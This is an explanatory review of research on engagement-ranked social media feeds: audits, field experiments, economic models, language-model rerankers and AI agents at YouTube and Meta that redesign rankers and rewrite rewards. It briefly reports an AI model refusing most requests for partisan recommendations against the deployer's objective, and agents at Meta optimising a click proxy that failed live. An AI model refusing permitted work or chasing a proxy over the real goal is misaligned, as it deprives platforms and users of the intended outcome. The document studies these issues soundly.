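In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users directly whether they wanted to see particular tweets, instead of inferring this from values reported on a questionnaire. They recruited 806 US users in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets that the ranker would have shown each participant, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that the participant followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotion its author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

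The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Readers' judgement | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would put the average ranked tweet above about 68 per cent of the chronological ones for anger. A difference of 0.06 would put it above about 52 per cent, barely more than half. The ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both by 0.24), and made readers think worse of their political opponents (by 0.17).

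The first and last rows are best read together. Over all tweets, engagement ranking did slightly better than showing the latest tweets at giving people what they said they wanted, so engagement has some value as a proxy. Among political tweets, it did worse. Earlier tests inside Twitter had found that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer, so a team judging the feed by time spent would have considered it a success. The difference between political tweets and tweets overall is consistent with Facebook's decision to drop some engagement signals only for politics and health.

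Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets, using the ten that each participant said they most wanted. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, almost entirely because it dropped tweets by the participant's opponents and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Ranking by what readers say they want would therefore fix the proxy failure but not the externality.

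When two tweets had the same rating, the researchers broke the tie in favour of the less hostile one. This small change reduced hostility considerably without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The result comes from a pool of twenty tweets, half of which the engagement ranker had picked. A platform could choose from thousands, including civil posts by opponents, and experiments that reorder live feeds with a language model have since come closer to that.

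The sample was younger than the Twitter users in a national survey (53 per cent were under 35, against 33 per cent) and more Democratic (56 per cent against 43). Participants also rated every tweet, which people don't do when they normally read a feed, and they may have misjudged authors' anger, though labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results. The ranker also influenced the chronological feed, because people follow accounts it has shown them and authors learn to write the kind of posts it promotes. The comparison may therefore understate the ranker's total effect.

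### Six weeks without toxic posts

In the summer of 2022, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Rafael Jiménez-Durán, Jesse McCrosky and Mateusz Stalinski ran an experiment that, unlike either audit, changed what people saw in daily use. They persuaded 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to install an extension that hid toxic posts and comments for a randomly chosen group for six weeks. One of the four describes the experiment in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

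The extension gave every text a toxicity score between 0 and 1 and hid anything at 0.2 or above, which is roughly anything that at least two people in ten would call rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. This low threshold catches a lot of ordinary rudeness as well as abuse. Exposure to toxic text fell by as much as the gap between the median user and a user whose feed was among the least toxic 2 per cent. The mix of subjects, from sport to politics, hardly changed.

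People used the platforms less. An index of engagement that combined time, posts viewed, reactions, clicks and advertising fell by 0.054 standard deviations across the three sites. The effect was weakest on YouTube and strongest on Facebook, where daily time fell by about 9 per cent and users saw and clicked on fewer advertisements. Part of the lost time went to other sites such as Reddit, but an A/B test on Facebook would still count it as a loss.

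Users also wrote less toxic posts themselves. The extension never hid anything they wrote, so their own behaviour had changed in response to what they read. If this holds more widely, removing a toxic post also prevents some of the posts it would have provoked. A company's average A/B test would then undercount the benefit, because a politer user's friends benefit too, and most of them are in the comparison group or in no test at all.

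A fall in engagement does not by itself show whether users were better or worse off. To separate engagement from welfare, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to click to see the comments. The researchers also asked how much participants would want to be paid to read similar posts later, reasoning that people demand more for work they dislike. Some toxic posts raised the amount they asked for and others did not. Toxicity therefore attracts clicks fairly reliably but harms readers only some of the time, so clicks are a poor guide to whether a post harms its readers.

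Throughout the six weeks, the platforms kept supplying treated users with as much toxic material as everyone else, though the extension hid it. This fits badly with the feedback loop that Epstein and colleagues propose. Treated users could not react to toxic posts they no longer saw, so a ranker that learns quickly from replies should have started to offer them fewer. Perhaps the rankers relied on older history or on what similar users did, and six weeks was too short. Even so, the result means that nobody has yet observed the loop operating in either direction.

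The experiment has other weaknesses. Volunteers who accept an extension that monitors their browsing are not typical users. Hiding posts also leaves less to read, so some of the drop in time spent may come from having fewer posts rather than less toxicity. A platform would replace the hidden posts with other content.

### Why competition may not clean up the feed

*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study competition between platforms when toxic posts eventually drive some users away. In the model, a rival with a more pleasant feed often fails to win those users over. Jiménez-Durán also worked on this paper.

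The model has two platforms, an established one and a newcomer, and users slightly prefer the established one if all else is equal. Each platform chooses how much harmful content to show, defined as content that lowers a user's well-being but makes the user stay longer. "Rational" users take the harm into account when they choose a platform, while "naive" users do not. Showing more harmful content increases the time spent by everyone who stays but risks losing the rational users.

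In an invented example, a platform without rivals has 100 potential users, each either naive or rational. A feed full of harmful posts attracts only the naive users, who spend 90 minutes a day on it. A milder feed attracts everyone, for 60 minutes a day each. If 20 users are rational, the harmful feed gets 80 × 90 = 7,200 minutes a day and the milder one gets 100 × 60 = 6,000, so the platform chooses the harmful feed. If 40 are rational, the harmful feed gets only 60 × 90 = 5,400 minutes, so the platform chooses the milder one.

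If a rival platform enters, the 40 rational users can leave, and the first platform must make its feed even milder to keep them, which lowers use to, say, 50 minutes a day per user. Keeping everyone then yields 5,000 minutes a day, less than the 5,400 it can get from the naive users alone, so the platform gives up the rational users and fills the feed with harmful posts. Banchio and colleagues prove a version of this result. When the established platform's advantage is large enough, competition leaves users worse off than monopoly if the share of rational users is intermediate, and better off if the share is large.

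The people who leave don't gain much either. When few users are rational, those users move to the newcomer. Their only alternative is a feed they cannot stand, so the newcomer can add harmful content until they are barely better off than with no social media. Weakening the established platform doesn't help anyone in this case. Warning labels and similar measures, which turn naive users into rational ones, reduce harmful content in the model, but they can also bring everybody back to the dominant platform. Banchio and colleagues conclude that regulators should plan competition policy, moderation rules and public awareness together.

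In this model, each platform knows exactly how its content affects people and shows harmful content because doing so is profitable. The harm is therefore an externality, even though it falls on the platform's own users.

How far the model applies depends on its definition of harmful content, which assumes a link between harm and engagement that the toxicity experiment only partly confirmed. Some toxic posts lowered welfare and attracted clicks, as the model assumes, but others attracted clicks and did no measurable damage. The paper also conjectures, without an estimate, that generative AI could strengthen the mechanism by making harmful but engaging content cheaper to produce.

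### Switching the ranking off in 2020

The best-known evidence against blaming ranking algorithms comes from the 2020 US election, when Meta let academics experiment on Facebook and Instagram. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and politically mixed sources. Their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings about the other party did not change measurably.

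The summary of the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andrew Guess, reports that in related experiments from the same project, attitudes also did not change when researchers reduced posts from like-minded sources, or when they reduced reshares. Facebook's own data scientists had regarded reshares as a central problem. They may have been right about the content reshares carried, even if it had little effect on opinions.

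The dispute over the chronological-feed study concerns its comparison group. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook temporarily changed its ranking around the election to slow false claims of voter fraud. Facebook made 63 of these emergency "break glass" changes, according to Courthouse News, and the critics estimate that they cut views of misinformation by at least 24 per cent. For part of the study, the ranked feed was therefore limiting misinformation more than usual. Guess and colleagues' finding that a chronological feed shows more untrustworthy content may reflect these emergency measures as much as ordinary ranking.

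Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this matters. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* explains that the full list of measures, with their dates, went to a congressional committee that never published it. A leaked memo describes 12 of the 63 measures. The objection is strong against the misinformation finding but weaker against the finding on attitudes, because a somewhat larger difference between the two feeds might still not have changed anyone's attitudes.

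A newer result from the same project supports that reading. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 16,000 consenting users. For three months around the election, the researchers removed posts by repeatedly untrustworthy sources from half of these users' feeds, which cut their exposure to such posts by about 70 per cent. None of the ten outcomes changed, including belief in false claims and polarisation.

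The lack of effect is not surprising for most people, because untrustworthy sources supplied only 1.1 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw, and cutting that share by 70 per cent barely changes the feed. The most exposed 2.5 per cent of users are a better test, because untrustworthy sources made up roughly 60 per cent of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. Outcomes for these users did not change either, though an estimate for such a small group is bound to be less precise.

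### What a few weeks can reveal about beliefs

A finding of "no measurable change" rules out only effects large enough for the study to detect. The chronological-feed experiment could detect a shift as small as about 0.03 standard deviations in hostility between the parties. By comparison, such hostility grew in the United States by about 1.1 standard deviations over the four decades to 2020, or less than 0.03 a year. The study would have missed an effect of 0.02 every three months, which would add up to 0.8 over ten years if nothing offset it. This calculation is not evidence that any such effect exists, and much of the growth in hostility came before social media.

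Switching a ranker off may also not undo the effects of having had it on. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* describes a seven-week experiment in the summer of 2023, in which Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues switched some of about 5,000 US users from X's chronological feed to its ranked one, and others the opposite way. Nature Asia reports that people who moved to the ranked feed engaged more, adopted more conservative policy priorities and became more likely to follow conservative activists. People who moved to the chronological feed hardly changed, probably because they kept following accounts that the ranker had led them to and so still saw posts from them.

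This is one possible explanation for the null results of 2020, when participants had already spent years with the ranker, though the X study concerned another platform three years later. The two studies also agree more than the headlines suggest, because the X experiment changed opinions on particular questions, such as the war in Ukraine, but did not change party loyalty or hostility between the parties. It shows that a ranker can change some political opinions within weeks. The shift towards conservative priorities is not in itself a harm, and the engagement target may not have caused it.

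None of these experiments could test the effect of changing a whole platform. Each changed the feeds of some volunteers while everyone else, including the people writing the posts, used the platform as before. If engagement ranking causes harm by encouraging politicians and publishers to write nastier posts, as Polish and Spanish parties told Facebook it did, volunteers with chronological feeds would still see those posts.

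Larooij and Törnberg's *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) examines a social network as a whole, using a small simulation in which language models played the users. Polarised accounts still attracted a disproportionate share of attention, even though no engagement ranker chose the posts. A plausible reason is that users repost what stirs them and follow whoever gets reposted, which promotes some of the same posts a ranker would. However, the language models learned from human writing, including a great deal of existing social media, so they may have reproduced habits people formed on ranked platforms. The simulation gives reason to doubt that abolishing engagement ranking would be enough, but it cannot show how much of the trouble on a real platform comes from the ranker.

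The claim about exposure has the best support. Milli and colleagues found that engagement ranking promoted hostile political posts on Twitter, and Guess and colleagues' data show that incivility on Facebook fell when the ranking was removed. However, the ranked feeds of 2020 carried less misinformation than unranked ones. It is reasonably clear that ranked feeds keep people on a site for longer, and that hiding toxic posts makes people use a site less and write more politely, though the evidence on hiding posts comes from a single experiment with 742 volunteers. None of the experiments that measured political hostility over weeks or months supports the popular belief that engagement ranking has made Americans hate their political opponents, and the effect over years remains untested.

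## Language models that rank posts

The field experiments of 2020 and 2022 changed feeds in crude ways, such as showing the newest posts first or hiding rude ones. A language model allows finer changes because it can take account of a post's subject and its author's attitude. In the simplest arrangement, a program sends the model a description of what a user recently read or watched, a list of candidate posts and an instruction, and the model returns the list in a new order. The model can instead score each post for a quality such as hostility, and ordinary code then moves posts up or down accordingly. Both methods re-rank the feed, meaning that they reorder posts another system has already selected. A company can also build its main ranker on the design of a language model and train it on records of users' behaviour to predict likes and replies.

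A ranker that understands content better should make the choice of objective matter more. The simple model in which engagement is value plus provocation (U = V + H) and welfare is W = V − 2H shows why. Let V and H vary equally, and suppose that a ranker predicts its target imperfectly, with a correlation of r between prediction and truth and errors unrelated to V or H. If it picks the top post out of 1,000, the expected welfare is:

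- −2.29 × r if it predicts engagement
- +7.25 × r if it predicts welfare

With a mediocre ranker (r = 0.5), the result is −1.1 under one target and +3.6 under the other. With a good ranker (r = 0.9), the results are −2.1 and +6.5, so the gap between the two targets grows from 4.8 to 8.6.

### Reordering YouTube's recommendations

*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) compares the rankings that the same language models produced when given different objectives. The researchers used desktop browsing records that the media-monitoring company Nielsen collected from US adults between October 2021 and December 2022. The records listed the videos people had watched but not what YouTube had recommended beside them. An earlier study had reconstructed the recommendations with automated accounts that watched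 the same videos in the same order and saved up to thirty suggestions after each. Ghasemian and colleagues divided the viewing histories and reconstructed recommendations into 9,848 overlapping sessions from 97 people. Each session has ten watched videos and thirty candidates for ranking, with at least five of the watched videos and at least five of the candidates concerning politics or society.

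The three models were GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen3.8, a large model whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers gave them summaries of the video transcripts, each at most 150 words long. In one prompt, they asked the models only for the best match with the viewing history. In the other, they also asked them to broaden the range of subjects and political views, and to rank conspiratorial or extremist political videos lower. For comparison, they ranked the videos without a language model's judgement, by turning each into a list of numbers (an embedding) and sorting them by similarity to the history.

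The table shows the probability that a conspiratorial or extremist video ranks above a randomly chosen other video from the same list. A value of 0.5 means the ranking neither promotes nor demotes such videos. The figures cover the 5,965 sessions with right-leaning histories, because the data contained far fewer sessions with left-leaning histories.

| Ranking | History only | With the further objective | Difference |
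|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 0.48 | – | – |
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.68 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

When prompted only to match a person's viewing history, two of the three models ranked extremist and conspiratorial videos higher than YouTube did. The videos' weighted share of the top five places rose from 0.20 in YouTube's order to 0.35. The fuller prompt, which added a further objective, lowered the share to between 0.10 and 0.15 on all three models. People who had watched more of this material also had more of it at the top of their lists. The history-only prompt strengthened that link, and the fuller prompt weakened it.

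The history-only prompt did not mention politics, but it raised the probability that a video with the viewer's own political leaning would rank above another from 0.50 to between 0.59 and 0.71. In artificial sessions built to test whether the models ranked by subject or by party, they ranked mostly by subject on abortion and immigration, even when that put videos from the other side higher. On elections, a subject that overlaps with many others, they ranked by party. When every candidate video was about the same subject, all the rankers favoured the viewer's side. An instruction to match someone's history does not specify which aspects of the history to match, and the aspects the models matched varied with the subject.

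Rankings from the fuller prompt matched viewers' interests less closely. With the history-only prompt, a video on the viewer's main subjects ranked above another with a probability of 0.57 to 0.61, which fell to 0.54 or 0.55 with the further objective. That is still slightly above YouTube's 0.51, but YouTube does not rank by similarity, so the higher figure doesn't mean that viewers would be as satisfied with the new order as they are with YouTube's. In the 1.1 per cent of sessions where the video the person watched next was among the candidates, YouTube ranked it well above chance. Ghasemian and colleagues did not show the new lists to viewers, so the effect on watch time is unknown.

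Some of the labels for extremist and conspiratorial content may also be wrong. GPT-4o-mini assigned them, and human judges who checked a sample agreed with the label on only 62 per cent of the videos it had flagged. The judges agreed only moderately with each other. A ranker that scores well on this measure may therefore demote some legitimate political videos.

### What the newer models add

Changing the prompt had a larger effect on the two more capable models than on GPT-4o-mini. One would expect this if better understanding makes the choice of objective matter more, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in ways other than capability.

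GPT-5.6 Sol's larger difference came entirely from demoting harmful videos more effectively. When Ghasemian and colleagues explicitly asked for partisan recommendations in the artificial sessions, Sol refused 590 of 600 requests. They suspect that similar built-in restraint kept it from promoting extremist videos under the history-only prompt, but they couldn't observe this. If they are right, OpenAI's training acted as a second objective that a platform using the model would not have chosen and might not know about.

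The embeddings promoted problematic videos more than any of the language models did, so crude similarity is enough for a ranker to do this kind of damage. The embeddings also could not take an instruction such as "keep the subject but demote conspiracy theories". In this study, the main advantage of the language models was that they could correct the ranking.

### Moving hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested whether such a correction affects readers. Their experiment ran on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants over ten days. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the procedure. A browser extension intercepted each participant's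 "For You" feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. About a tenth of what participants saw before the intervention met this standard.

After three days with the normal feed, the extension reordered the feeds of randomly chosen participants for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts down. In the other, with 529, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that matched the reader's politics. Jia, a co-author, told Northeastern Global News that they "didn't remove anything", to avoid concerns about censorship. However, exposure to hostile posts fell by 91 per cent in the first experiment, so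 most readers never scrolled far enough to find them.

The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both effects are only just statistically significant, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17. Moving hostile posts down also reduced people's anger by about 5 points out of 100 and their sadness by about 4 while they were using the feed. The effect on emotions was no longer detectable by the end of the study.

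With the same scoring tool, people's feelings became warmer or colder depending on which way the extension moved the posts. This is good evidence that the objective matters and that hostile posts can change attitudes within a week. Facebook's experiment with a chronological feed had no measurable effect on hostility, but that does not contradict this finding. Showing the newest posts first gave people less uncivil content but more political content, whereas Piccardi's team moved one kind of post and left the rest of the feed largely alone.

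The evidence on engagement is weaker than it first appears. In the 2024 version of the paper, Piccardi and colleagues report no significant effect on visits, likes, reposts or time spent, and infer that any real effect would be small.

| Measure | Control | Fewer hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Share of posts liked | 4.96% | 4.15% |
| Share of posts reposted | 0.74% | 0.46% |

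Reposting was 38 per cent lower and liking 16 per cent lower. These differences could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out real effects, which would matter to a platform. In the group with more hostile posts, both rates were higher than in its control group. But hostile political posts drew no more engagement than other political posts. If that holds generally, a platform could replace hostile posts with milder political ones without losing much engagement.

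The participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political, so the effect on an average user is probably smaller. The study also can't show whether the warmer feelings lasted, although a platform that adopted the ranking would keep applying it.

### Surveys and approval across parties

A platform can also ask its users what they value. Meta's *Ranking and Content* explains that the company surveys people about whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict which other posts people will find worthwhile. These predictions are part of the overall score. Users can answer for only a tiny fraction of posts, so the ranker must generalise from those answers, and a better understanding of content could help it do so.

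Better predictions of what individual readers want would still leave out everyone else's interests. In the experiment by Milli and colleagues, ranking by readers' stated wishes reduced angry, partisan and hostile posts but risked reinforcing echo chambers, in which people mostly see their own side's views. Ranking by approval across groups is meant to address this. On a platform where 70 per cent of users are Democrats, an attack on Republicans might please 90 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans, or 66 per cent of all users. A report on a local flood might please 55 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans, or 53.5 per cent of all users. The attack would rank first by total approval, but the flood report would rank first by approval in the less favourable group, with 50 per cent against 10 per cent.

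*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea and four other alternatives to the platforms' own ranking. A browser extension changed the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. The analysis covers 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the normal ranking. All five rankers used language-model classifiers of some kind. The table shows the statistically significant effects that the paper highlights for individual rankers on hostility, trust and user experience. It leaves out effects on time spent. Hostility and user experience are in standard deviations, and lower values mean less hostility but a worse experience.

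| Ranker | Change to the feed | Hostility between parties | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion or reasoning | None detected | – |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, outrage and similar material | −0.042 | More trust in other people |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | None detected | User experience −0.064 |
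| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones a language model expects both parties to value | None detected | – |
| Add News | Adds news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 | User experience −0.068 |

Averaged over all five rankers, hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment on X, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other party, while some of the 1.5 degrees comes from people feeling cooler towards their own.

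Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to the flood example, did not clearly reduce hostility. It significantly reduced time on X but not on Facebook or Reddit. These results are weak evidence against ranking by cross-party approval in general, because a language model predicted what average Republicans and Democrats would value and no real voters approved the posts. The differences between the rankers are also uncertain, because all five estimates were in the direction of less hostility and the two versions of Uprank Bridging, only one of which demoted toxic posts, did not differ significantly.

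The effects on time were small. On average across the five rankers, people spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook, 12 seconds less on Reddit and 19 seconds more on X. Every ranker except Diverse Approval appeared to reduce time on Facebook and Reddit, in most cases by a statistically significant amount, and to increase it on X. Stray and colleagues take the increase on X as evidence that a ranking can be better for society without reducing use of the platform. The increase does show that X's feed was not getting as much time from these users as it could have. But X ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions, so more time does not necessarily mean a higher score on X's own target.

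Users reported slightly worse experiences across the five rankers combined, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts that users had not chosen to follow, and the researchers suspect that people dislike seeing unwelcome news and having their assumptions contradicted. A platform that reduced hostility this way might find that its users liked the feed less, which is another reason to ask whose goal a ranking serves. The experiment found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

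Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform applied such a ranking to everyone, since politicians and publishers would then have a reason to write more constructive posts. They might also learn to write posts that a classifier rates as constructive but that are not. A language model's score for compassion is itself a proxy, and neither field experiment could test how reliable it remains when people try to game it, because they had no reason to adapt their posts to browser extensions used by a few thousand volunteers.

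### What X's Grok-based ranker predicts

X has replaced its main ranker with Phoenix, which is based on a language model's design and still ranks posts by engagement. Elon Musk, who owns X, said in January 2026 that the feed had been "purely AI" driven since November, according to Social Media Today. xAI's *X algorithm*, the documentation released that month, says that X has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

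In descriptions of this ranker, "Grok" refers mainly to how the network is built. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. X adapted it from the published code of Grok-1, an earlier xAI language model, according to *Phoenix* (2026), the documentation for this part of the code. X gave the network new inputs suited to recommendation and blocked it from comparing candidate posts with each other, so that a post's score depends on the user and the post, not on the other posts in the batch.

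Phoenix learns to predict the actions that make up X's weighted score, from likes and replies to blocks and reports, whereas a language model learns to predict the next word in a text. According to Social Media Today's *X (formerly Twitter) Open Source Algorithm Ranking Factors*, Twitter's 2023 ranker also used predicted actions, such as a like or a stay of at least two minutes in a conversation. Phoenix changed X's method of prediction far more than it changed the set of predicted actions.

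Outsiders still can't see everything that determines a feed. Glitchwire's *X Open Sources Its Algorithm Again* notes that the January release left out certain thresholds, age limits for posts and some of the services the ranker depends on. X has since published its weights, but the documentation for Phoenix describes the code as an example, so it may not match the running system in every detail. Leibniz-HBI also considers it unclear what part the Grok model itself plays in choosing posts. The best audits of X's feed used data from 2023 and 2024, before the date Musk gave for the change, so they cannot show whether the new ranker promotes more or less hostile material than the old one.

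The timing of X's correction for ragebait suggests that a more advanced predictor did not solve the problem by itself. According to Nikita Bier, X gave more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts in July 2026. The feed had by then been "purely AI" for about eight months, by Musk's account. If both are right, the new ranker kept rewarding angry replies until staff changed how much replies counted.

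Friendship between users is only a rough sign that a reply is friendly. Facebook found that reshares led to arguments between relatives. A language model could read the replies and separate thanks from insults. X could then train its ranker to predict each kind of reply and give insults a negative weight.

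## AI agents that redesign the ranking system at YouTube and Meta

Google and Meta also use AI agents, built on language models, to do some of the work of the engineers who build their rankers. An agent writes a change to the ranker's code, trains the changed model, reads the results and tries something else. It doesn't order posts itself. Engineers have long improved rankers by testing changes and keeping the ones that raise a target. Agents that do the same work faster therefore offer the most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up the pursuit of a proxy.

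### Two loops at YouTube

In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, Wang, Wu and colleagues at Google (2026) describe agents that redesign the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. The model learns to predict a reward, a number that YouTube calculates from what a user does during a session. YouTube judges the finished model by "north star" metrics, the top-level business measures it most wants to raise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward and these metrics can diverge, and that a model may get better at predicting a badly defined reward while users become less satisfied.

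Measuring the north star metrics requires live users and takes days or weeks, but YouTube can train a model and test its predictions on recorded data within hours. The system therefore has two agents, both running mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The offline agent runs the fast loop. Every five minutes, it reads the ranker's current configuration and the history of earlier attempts, and proposes changes of about ten lines of code, each with a short explanation. It then starts training jobs and scores the resulting models on recorded data.

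The online agent runs the slow loop once a day. It ranks all the candidates by their predicted results on the north star metrics and starts live A/B tests of the top few. It also ends the tests of candidates that have dropped out of the top group.

Both agents work from a shared "Experiment Journal", which lists every configuration tried, its offline score and any live results. The journal lets the offline agent avoid changes that look good on recorded data but have failed with real users. On one tuning task, removing this history hurt the results at least as much as replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. People supply a research idea at the start and review the live metrics at the end.

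### An agent that rewrites the reward

Google gave the offline agent three roles. In the first two, it improves how the model trains and how its network is built, which makes the ranker better at optimizing the same reward. Because the reward doesn't change, the agent can compare candidates by their prediction error.

In the third role, the agent changes the reward that the ranking model is trained to predict. It searches the user logs for patterns, such as whether videos that people share also have longer watch times, then writes a new reward and trains a model on it. Prediction error is useless for comparing rewards, because a model that predicts only clicks will have a lower error than one that also predicts satisfaction, which is harder to predict. The agent therefore scores each model by a separate proxy, such as how well its predictions correlate with long watches. The best candidates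 go to live tests.

One reward the agent found multiplies the old formula by a new factor that reflects whether the user is "actively engaging" with content. Wang and colleagues leave out most of the details, but in the fragment they print, the factor appears to start at 1 and fall towards a minimum as an unnamed quantity rises. It may discount passive viewing. If so, it could bring the reward closer to what viewers value, since a video that plays for an hour to someone asleep would no longer count as an hour of interest. It could also favour videos that keep people tapping and commenting.

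The agent also adjusted four settings in the existing reward. Engineers had tried for several months without success to find values that improved both the YouTube-wide metric and the metric for this part of the site. The agent found such values in two weeks, using only live tests.

The table gives the effects of five launches on the two metrics. It leaves out two launches that mainly made training faster.

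| Change | YouTube-wide metric | Metric for this part of the site |
|---|---|---|
| New training method | +0.06% | +0.12% |
| New network structure | +0.06% | +0.14% |
| Refinement of that structure | −0.02% (not significant) | +0.12% |
| New reward | +0.05% | +0.17% |
| Four reward settings | +0.05% | +0.21% |

Refining the network structure raised the local metric but produced no detectable gain for YouTube as a whole, so some of the local gain may have been drawn away from other parts of the site.

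Facebook's staff used a user survey and experiments to choose the weights for its 2018 ranking score. At YouTube, an AI agent can now search for the weights that do best in live tests. How well this works for users depends on what the tests measure.

Wang and colleagues say the goal is long-term user satisfaction. The hundred or so signals that could go into the reward include survey answers and retention as well as watch time. But they don't name the north star metrics, which appear in the agents' published instructions only as "Metric#1" and "Metric#2", so an outsider cannot tell whether YouTube's agents are pursuing satisfaction or watch time. The instructions also contain a guardrail, a limit on how far a change may worsen some other measure. In the published example, the online agent must keep "Metric#3", which could be user complaints or the cost of running the model, from rising by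 more than 1 per cent.

### A hundred experiments a week

Wang and colleagues give order-of-magnitude estimates of roughly 1 to 10 experiments a week when engineers run them manually and roughly 100 when the agents do. An experiment used to take one to ten hours of an engineer's time and now takes none.

Using Gemini cost about $20,000 over six months, far less than an engineer's salary, but that figure covers only the language model. Training and testing a candidate model takes the same amount of computing whether a person or an agent designed it, so running ten times as many experiments takes about ten times as much computing.

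The agents' launches were good but not extraordinary. Wang and colleagues compared them with all the launches on the same part of YouTube over the previous six months. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64 per cent of the manual launches on the YouTube-wide metric and 73 per cent on the local one.

### Meta's agents and the predictable click

*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a proxy that failed at Meta. The researchers built agents to improve two models that suggest searches. One model chooses the suggestions a user sees after tapping the search bar but before typing. The other completes a query as the user types. Search suggestions lead people to content, and Meta judges them by engagement.

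The first version of the agents tried one change at a time and kept those that raised a score called Click AUPRC, which measures how well a model picks out the suggestions that users will click. The agents kept 10 of 64 changes to one model and 5 of 43 to another. But the gains in offline tests did not reliably carry over to live users.

Li and colleagues found that the score gave too much weight to clicks that were trivial to predict because the user already had a destination in mind. Suppose someone opens the same football club's page through the search bar every morning. A model that becomes more certain of this click gets a better score, but the user would have gone to the page anyway. This failure looks most like the causal kind, in which raising a proxy leaves the goal unchanged.

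The agents could not have discovered this from the score they were optimising. Engineers diagnosed the problem and looked at which offline measures had matched live results in earlier experiments. Predicting what people do after they click had matched better than predicting the click alone. They replaced the objective with a weighted sum of two prediction errors, where lower is better:

objective = 0.3 × click error + 0.7 × error on later actions

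They also rebuilt the agents. In each round of the second version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 collects ideas from the research literature and Meta's code, chooses about seven changes and writes the code for each. The modified models train in parallel, along with a control run that shows how much results vary by chance. A change must beat the control run by at least 0.0005 to count as a success.

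In 31 days, these agents completed 1,097 candidate runs on the model that makes suggestions before the user types, and accepted 325 of them. The objective fell from 0.6611 to 0.6388. About 85 per cent of the improvement came from predicting later actions, the part the engineers had given the larger weight. Two of the biggest single gains came from changing how the model trained on those actions.

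In an A/B test lasting more than a week, the final model increased searches by 0.23 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.15 points, but made suggestions appear more slowly. Li and colleagues note that an agent pursuing only quality does not reveal such a trade-off by itself. Speed was not part of the objective, so the search had no safeguard for it, and it would also have none against any social harm that the objective left out.

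The engineers corrected the mistake by replacing one measure of engagement with another that better predicted live engagement. They found the mistake because the live results were disappointing. A measure that favoured suggestions leading people into quarrels might have raised the number of searches, and then the live test would not have revealed the problem.

### What ten times more experiments buys

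Running ten times as many experiments brings less than ten times the improvement. If the effects of proposed changes follow a bell curve, the best of 10 independent trials is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it. A team that launches the best change it finds would therefore beat the mean by about 63 per cent more with 100 trials than with 10.

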